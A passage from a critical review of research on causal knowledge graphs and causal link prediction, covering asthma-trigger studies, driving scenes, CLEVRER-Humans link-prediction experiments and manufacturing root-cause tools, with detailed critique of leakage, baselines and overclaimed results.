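The differences for cough and medication are 0.14 and 0.07, far below the 0.8 and 0.9 in the example. Pollen was high on only 20 days, so 0.07 amounts to one or two days of medication. Wheezing was less common with pollen, and Venkataramanan and colleagues think the extra medication may explain this. The season could also explain any of these differences, since the pollen-free days came in winter, when colds are more common.

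*Determination of Personalized Asthma Triggers from Evidence based on Multimodal Sensing* (Venkataramanan, Kadariya and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, described the analysis as learning "causal associations". In the 2019 article, the team rightly "hesitate to make any claims about causality" and treat the correlations as hypotheses to test in a randomised trial.

Jaimini and Sheth continued to work on advice for individual patients. In *Publications*, Jaimini lists two papers from 2020, *Is it Safe for My Child's Asthma?* and *Personalized Healthcare and Causal Intervention*. *Personalized Bayesian Inference for Explainable Healthcare Management and Intervention* followed in 2024. Its keywords include patient-generated health data and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a probability distribution by drawing many samples from it. Bayesian inference suits a child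 with a few weeks of records because an analyst can start with an estimate based on other children's data, adjust it as the child's own data arrive, and report how uncertain it remains. The method does not by itself separate the effect of pollen from the effects of other things that change in spring.

In the University of Michigan profile *Utkarshani Jaimini*, Jaimini recalls kHealth as a system that could tell a parent whether today is safe for a child with asthma. The 2018 and 2019 studies only observed children, so they did not test whether such advice would improve their health.

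### Stop lines, jaywalkers and strollers

In 2024 the same team, Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, published *Causal Knowledge Graph for Scene Understanding in Autonomous Driving*, this time using real data on driving. The data came from PandaSet, a public collection of short street scenes that a sensor-equipped car recorded in California. The team derived a causal Bayesian network for the scenes and used it with the data to estimate the graph's effect weights.

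They report that a stop line has a larger causal effect on pedestrians walking with an object, such as a stroller, backpack or umbrella, and suggest that these pedestrians are "more responsible citizens". Jaywalking pedestrians make vehicles more likely to stop, and the effect is larger if the pedestrian has an object, which the team attributes to more alert drivers. If a pedestrian stands at a stop line and the vehicle does not identify the line, the vehicle keeps moving.

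The paper is very short and gives the directions of these effects but not their sizes. It refers to a code repository but does not report a margin of error or how many scenes or pedestrians were in each comparison. A reader therefore cannot tell how much carrying a backpack matters, or whether the difference could be due to chance.

The explanations about responsible pedestrians and alert drivers go well beyond the data. People with strollers may walk in places where traffic is slow. They may also wait until a car has stopped before they cross, in which case the stopped car causes the crossing and the arrow in the network points the wrong way. The definition of jaywalking is also a problem, because Jaimini and colleagues count any pedestrian walking in a scene without a stop line, which could include someone on the pavement or at a legal crossing with no line.

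The finding about the unidentified stop line differs because PandaSet's labels record what is on the road, not what a driving system recognised. To answer the question from these data, an analyst has to assume that a vehicle that misses a line behaves as if there were no line. This may be reasonable for a simple controller, but a vehicle that misses the line may still see the pedestrian and brake.

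An analyst could get a better estimate from observational scenes by comparing pedestrians with and without objects at the same kind of junction, with the same signals and similar traffic speeds. The analyst would also check whether each pedestrian stepped out before the car slowed. Even then, an unrecorded difference between the scenes could account for the result. Researchers could test the claim about drivers directly in a simulator by showing them crossings that are identical except for a stroller.

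### Estimating effects from the graph itself

In all these examples, the knowledge graph receives weights estimated or invented elsewhere. *CauseKG* (Huang and Vidal, 2024), an independent framework with a confusingly similar name, instead estimates a causal effect from an existing knowledge graph, using both the facts stored in the graph and those that can be inferred from them.

The CauseKG example is about whether prestigious authors receive better reviews. A paper has two authors, Eva with a prestige of 10 and Bob with 80, so the average is 45 and the paper belongs in the low-prestige group. But the database contains Bob under two identifiers and lists Eva only as the person who submitted the paper. A program that takes these records at face value counts Bob twice and omits Eva, so it gets an average of 80 and puts the paper in the high-prestige group. CauseKG applies the rules that an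 email address belongs to one person and that whoever submits a paper is one of its authors. It therefore merges Bob's two identifiers, adds Eva as an author and gets the correct average of 45. The user specifies the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. The software then builds a table from the corrected graph and estimates the effect with a standard statistical method.

Huang and Vidal tested this on simulated data with true effects they had set. They assigned duplicate identifiers to up to 75% of the more prestigious authors. As duplicates increased, CauseKG's error stayed about the same, while the error of CaRL, an earlier method for relational databases, grew. CauseKG was also more accurate without any duplicates because it used a better estimator for unbalanced groups, so only the widening of the gap as duplicates increased is evidence that the rules help.

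Among real submissions to conferences with double-blind review, where reviewers should not know who wrote a paper, papers by more prestigious authors had an acceptance rate about 5 percentage points higher. CauseKG attributed 0.3 points to prestige itself, and CaRL attributed 1.1. Nobody knows the true effect, but it should be near zero if the blinding works.

The same approach could help with the asthma data. A rule that albuterol is a rescue medication would let a query about medication include every record that mentions albuterol, whatever label the record uses. Huang and Vidal also state the assumptions behind their estimates, which Jaimini and Sheth did not do in 2022. One assumption is that the user has included every confounder. Rules can correct a miscounted author or an unrecognised medicine, but they can't show which children had colds if nobody recorded it.

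## Predicting missing causal links, 2024 to 2026

The asthma and driving graphs store known causal links. In the 2024 article *Causal Neurosymbolic AI*, Jaimini and colleagues treat the search for unknown causes as knowledge graph completion, which means using the facts in a graph to work out which facts are missing.

### From sensor records to missing links

Their design has three layers, which they illustrate with an assembly line where four robots build toy rockets, each from a base, two body parts and a nose. The data layer holds sensor readings, such as gripper load and conveyor speed, along with what the engineers know about the line. Experts and standard algorithms use these to draw a causal network. In the symbolic layer, developers convert the network into a CausalKG that follows the 2023 ontology, and merge it with an existing graph of the robots, sensors and normal ranges. The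 neurosymbolic layer turns the merged graph into lists of numbers, from which a program predicts missing links. If a rocket comes off the line without its nose, an engineer could then ask what probably caused the fault. The article describes this use but reports no trial of it.

Jaimini and colleagues map this task onto causal discovery, the established field of inferring causal networks from data, but the two rely on different evidence. A discovery algorithm given the invented ice cream records would find that drownings occur on 10% of hot days, whether sales are high or low, and on 2% of cold days, so it would remove any link between sales and drownings. A link predictor proposes new causal links that resemble those already in the graph, without using the daily records. It therefore needs correct links to start from, and it will also propose links that resemble any false ones.

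Jaimini, Henson and Sheth first reported the experiments in *CausalDisco* (2024), which presented the method as causal discovery. The latest version, *CausalLP*, more accurately describes the task as finding missing relations in an incomplete causal network. The results are the same in both.

### One collision as arithmetic

The experiments use CLEVRER-Humans, a set of human judgements about computer-generated videos in which cubes, balls and cylinders collide. To build it, Mao, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to complete sentences such as "____ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". This produced 1,724 descriptions of events in 100 videos, which the team used to train a program to describe events in the other videos. Workers then discarded the wrong descriptions and rated how responsible one event was for another, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

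Suppose a red cube hits a yellow ball, the ball hits a blue cylinder, and the cylinder moves. In what Jaimini and colleagues call causal explanation, the program has to name the type of event that made the ball hit the cylinder (a collision). In causal prediction, it has to name the type of event that follows (a movement). They add shortcut links from each event to the types of its causes and effects, so that each answer is the missing end of a single link.

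To fill the gap, the program uses an embedding, which gives every event, event type and relation a list of numbers. In TransE, the simplest of the four methods tested, a link is plausible if the numbers for its subject plus those for its relation come close to those for its object. In an invented example with two numbers per list (real lists are much longer), "ball hits cylinder" is (1, 2) and the relation "causes an event of type" is (3, −1), which add up to (4, 1). If "move" is at (4, 2), "collide" at (4, 4) and "exit" at (7, 5), their distances from (4, 1) are 1, 3 and 5, so the program ranks "move" first. The numbers start out random. During training, the program adjusts them until known links score better than false ones, which it makes by replacing the subject or object of a known link.

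Another of the four methods, DistMult, multiplies the three lists together position by position and adds up the products. Because the order of multiplication makes no difference, it always gives "A causes B" and "B causes A" the same score. That is a serious limitation for a model of causation, but these tests would not reveal it because every test question runs from an event to a type.

The main measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer. If the right answers to three questions rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. A perfect score is 1. The videos contain 27 kinds of event, so ranking them in random order would score about 0.14 on average. Ranking the most common kinds first would score higher, but neither version of the paper reports that score. It would have been a useful baseline, because "things that get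 hit usually move" is a good guess in these videos without any knowledge of the particular collision.

### Do the weights help?

CLEVRER-Humans has 891 event graphs. Jaimini and colleagues removed links with a rating of 1, links that created cycles, and graphs that were then too small or shallow, which left 764 graphs. They trained each embedding method with and without the ratings. To include the ratings, they used an add-on called FocusE, which adjusts each link's score according to its rating so that highly rated links have more influence on training.

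They also divided the data in two ways. The usual method assigns links at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. This can reveal test answers during training. For example, a test question may be what type of event the collision causes, when the training data already includes the link from the collision to the cylinder's movement. The team therefore introduced a "Markov-based" split, which uses 612 whole graphs for training and cuts each of the other 152 in two near the top. Links that cross the cut are kept for testing. The program also trains on the earlier events of the cut graphs for prediction, and on the later events for explanation.

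The weights raised mean reciprocal rank by these amounts, averaged over the embedding methods:

| Split | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 79% |
| Markov-based | 115% | 39% |

These gains are large but relative, so the scores may still be low. It is also unclear whether the ratings produced the gains, because the weighted models use both the ratings and FocusE, while the others use neither. Shuffling the ratings among the links and retraining would separate the two effects. If the gain remained, it would have nothing to do with causal strength.

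*CausalLP* reports conflicting results for the two splits and does not resolve the conflict. Its discussion section attributes higher scores on the random split, with and without weights, to leaked answers. But its results section reports that the Markov-based split scored 0.75% higher for explanation with weights and 15% higher for prediction without them. If the Markov-based split did remove leaks, scores should have fallen unless its questions were also easier.

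Leakage also affects Jaimini and colleagues' evidence that domain knowledge helps. On the random split, adding the events' types and the objects involved raised weighted scores by 33% for explanation and 29% for prediction. But if the training data already links the collision to a later event, adding that event's type completes the answer.

### Responsibility is not an effect

*CausalLP* defines a weight in its method section as the total causal effect, estimated by intervention, but its experiment uses the workers' ratings as weights. A rating of 4 does not measure how much the chance of a movement would change without the collision, and no one intervened to obtain it.

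Mao and colleagues warn in a footnote that their event graphs differ from causal graphical models and may not obey the same rules of inference. For 50 videos, they also compared the human judgements with a counterfactual test that removes the objects in the earlier event and checks whether the later event still happens. The test confirmed only 54% of the links that people considered causal, and people accepted only 61% of the links that the test identified. A much cruder rule, that an earlier event causes a later one if they share an object, covered 96% of the links people accepted. Mao and colleagues think the wording "responsible for" may partly explain this.

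So a program can do well on this benchmark by learning how people assign responsibility. Predicting those judgments is useful for explaining events in terms people accept, but an effect weight is supposed to measure something else. The videos come from a physics simulator, so researchers could have deleted the red cube and run the scene again to see whether the cylinder still moves. Repeating this with slightly different starting positions would give effect weights of the kind Jaimini and Sheth defined in 2022.

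FocusE causes a further difficulty because it treats a low weight as a sign that the link is probably false, when the weight may only mean that the effect is small. Doctors may be sure that mild air pollution has a small effect on coughing but doubt a new drug's apparently large effect. If a graph stores only one number for each link, the training program cannot determine whether that number represents strength or certainty.

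### Backdoor paths

The Markov-based split did not stop all the leaks. In a follow-up, *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction*, Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2024) looked for backdoor paths, which connect a cause to its effect through a common cause of both. In the collision, the red cube's impact made the ball hit the cylinder, and a rater may also hold that impact responsible for the cylinder's movement. A program trained on the link from the impact to the movement has already learned something about the movement before it has to predict what the ball's hit caused.

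Their method, CausalLPBack, removes such paths from the training and test data. They tried a minimum removal, which covers only paths through direct causes of the event in question, and a maximum removal, which covers every backdoor path. These are the average scores for prediction with weights:

| Embedding method | Paths left in | Maximum removal | Minimum removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.787 | 0.515 | 0.481 |
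| DistMult | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| HolE | 0.490 | 0.310 | 0.256 |
| ComplEx | 0.350 | 0.334 | 0.249 |

Jaimini and colleagues conclude that backdoor paths had inflated mean reciprocal rank by at least 30%. For prediction, this matches the average over the four methods, but not every individual method. With maximum removal, the inflation for weighted ComplEx was only about 5%. Without weights, two of the twelve combinations of method and graph scored higher after maximum removal. But most scores fell, and the earlier results on the Markov-based split were probably too high for the same reason.

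It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to leakage, because deleting links also leaves the program less to learn from, and the team did not compare this with deleting the same number of links at random. Oddly, the minimum removal usually lowered scores more than the maximum removal, a result the team leaves for later study. After minimum removal, three of the four methods without weights averaged between 0.07 and 0.13, which is worse than putting the 27 event types in random order.

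CausalLPBack deletes the links that run through a common cause. The team presents this as a form of backdoor adjustment, Pearl's method for dealing with confounders, but backdoor adjustment keeps the common cause in the analysis. To adjust the ice cream example for temperature, an analyst compares high-sales and low-sales days that were equally hot, and finds no difference in drownings. Deleting the links can make a test fairer, but it doesn't estimate an effect.

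### Adding the mediators

The best scores came from a third experiment, reported in *HyperCausalLP* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024). It stored mediators on the causal links, using a hyper-relational graph like the one proposed in 2022. For example, the link from the red cube's impact to the cylinder's movement records the ball's hit as the intermediate event. The four earlier methods cannot use such annotations, so the team chose StarE, a neural network in which each event's numbers also depend on its neighbours and on the annotations of its links.

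| Task and graph | Best method without mediators | StarE with mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, causal links only | 0.383 (TransE) | 0.706 |
| Prediction, event types added | 0.471 (HolE) | 0.774 |
| Explanation, causal links only | 0.480 (TransE) | 0.711 |
| Explanation, event types added | 0.475 (TransE) | 0.781 |

StarE ranked the right type first in 55 to 69% of cases, compared with 28 to 41% for TransE or HolE in the same rows of the results table. Jaimini and colleagues attribute the gain to the mediators. But StarE is a larger and more modern kind of model, and they did not run it on the same graph with the mediator annotations removed, so the gain could come from the model, the mediators or both.

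The mediators may also reveal part of the answer. In the paper's definition of the task, the question includes the mediator, so someone predicting what the red cube's impact will lead to would already know that the ball will hit the cylinder. Elsewhere, though, the paper attaches mediators only to the ordinary links between events, not to the shortcut links it tests. The main text also doesn't explain how the team split the data, which matters after two papers on leakage.

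According to the abstract, mediators improved mean reciprocal rank by 5.94% on average. But the scores in the table show gains of 48 to 84%, or 0.23 to 0.32 in absolute terms, and the paper doesn't explain how the 5.94% was calculated.

### An answer of one word

In November 2024 the team demonstrated the link predictor at the International Semantic Web Conference in Baltimore. *Visual Causal Question and Answering with Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024) describes the system, in which a user picks a video and an event, then asks for the event's cause or effect. When asked why the yellow ball hit the light blue cylinder, the system returned the event type "comeFrom", meaning that something came from somewhere. The system used DistMult, which scored 0.37 without weights and 0.56 with them.

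This falls short of the explanations Sheth had argued for, because the answer leaves out which object came, the chain of events, and what would have happened otherwise. A CausalKG could supply the first two if the program followed its links and reported the particular events, but the task is only to predict the type. Jaimini and colleagues invited visitors to try the system but report no results from them. They leave "what if" questions, which CausalKG was designed in 2022 to answer, to future work.

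### Back to the factory

Jaimini, Henson and colleagues returned to the rocket line in a short paper from the same conference, *Causal Neuro-Symbolic AI for Root Cause Analysis in Smart Manufacturing*. They planned to explain why a finished rocket lacked a part, using data from the real line and from a simulator. They list the expected benefits, including counterfactual analysis, but give no numerical results.

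Results for the rocket line came a year later with a different method. *CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which Jaimini, Henson and Sheth co-wrote, describes a diagnostic assistant of the same name. It uses standard causal discovery on eight sensor variables instead of link prediction. It runs the algorithms repeatedly on resampled data and drops links whose estimated strength varies too much. It then calculates total effects by multiplying the strengths along each path and adding up the products. If a one-unit rise in A raises B by 0.5, and a one-unit rise in B raises C by 0.4, the path through B contributes 0.2 to the effect of A on C.

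CausalTrace ranked the causes of known faults with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a ranking by correlation. When the team removed the knowledge graph and ontology, the output was harder to interpret and occasionally included invalid causal paths, which suggests that the explicit knowledge helps with the causal analysis too. But the only score the team reports for this version is the word overlap between its answers and reference answers, which fell from 0.91 to 0.56. That score does not show how much the knowledge graph improves the ranking of causes.

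One of CausalTrace's checks is also unreliable. To validate an effect of A on B, the program compares B in records where A is high with B in records where A is low. This measures the correlation between A and B rather than the effect of changing A. Suppose a network wrongly contains an arrow from ice cream sales to drownings, with an effect of 4.8 percentage points. In the records, drownings occur on 8.4% of high-sales days and 3.6% of low-sales days. The difference is also 4.8 points, so the false arrow would pass.

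The evaluation includes the closest thing to a user study in this research. Three manufacturing experts and three computer scientists rated how well each of CausalTrace's answers matched a reference answer, and the average was 4.59 out of 5. Shyalika and colleagues did not test whether operators found faults faster with CausalTrace, understood the production line better, or knew when to distrust the tool.

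Its successor, CausalPulse, is being deployed at a Bosch plant in South Carolina that makes oxygen sensors, where scrap costs about $15 million a year (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, *CausalPulse*, 2026). Discovery algorithms propose causal links between the settings and measurements of the grinding process, and rules from experts exclude impossible ones. For example, a measurement at a late stage cannot affect one at an earlier stage. These rules are a good use of the explicit knowledge that Sheth called for.

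The success rates of 98.0% and 98.73% measure whether the software's agents planned the right steps, called the right tools, reused earlier results and worked together, not whether the diagnosis was right. On the Bosch data, the top-ranked variable was a true cause in 44% of cases, and at least one true cause was among the top three in 73%. On average, 46% of the variables the software named were correct, and it found 40% of the true causes. For these figures, Shyalika and colleagues counted the variables that changed at the moment of the fault as its causes, though some of them could be symptoms.

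CausalTrace and CausalPulse, like CausalKG, aim to combine causal networks with explicit knowledge. But neither paper cites the 2022 article or the link-prediction experiments, and neither system predicts causes by completing a graph.

### Who else uses it?

Jaimini completed a doctorate in 2025 with a dissertation whose title includes "Knowledge Graph Enabled Causal Discovery", according to *Utkarshani Jaimini, PhD*, a staff profile from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, where Jaimini now teaches. Jaimini describes the dissertation's aim as developing causal models that can explain themselves to users. The research also led to three patent filings with Bosch on hyper-relational graphs and backdoor paths, so the company evidently sees some commercial value in it.

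Jaimini has also tried to build a wider field around the idea. Jaimini's *CausalNeSy Call for papers* (2025) announced a first workshop on causal neurosymbolic AI at that year's Extended Semantic Web Conference in Slovenia. The 2026 edition, described on the CausalNeSy Workshop's page *2nd Causal Neuro-symbolic Artificial Intelligence (Causal NeSy) Workshop*, extends the subject to language models and AI agents.

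Jaimini, Henson and Sheth ran all the experiments on CausalKG's link predictors, and no outside group appears to have repeated them or built a system on the framework. An outside group could use the public CLEVRER-Humans data to run the two missing comparisons: StarE without mediators and FocusE with shuffled ratings.
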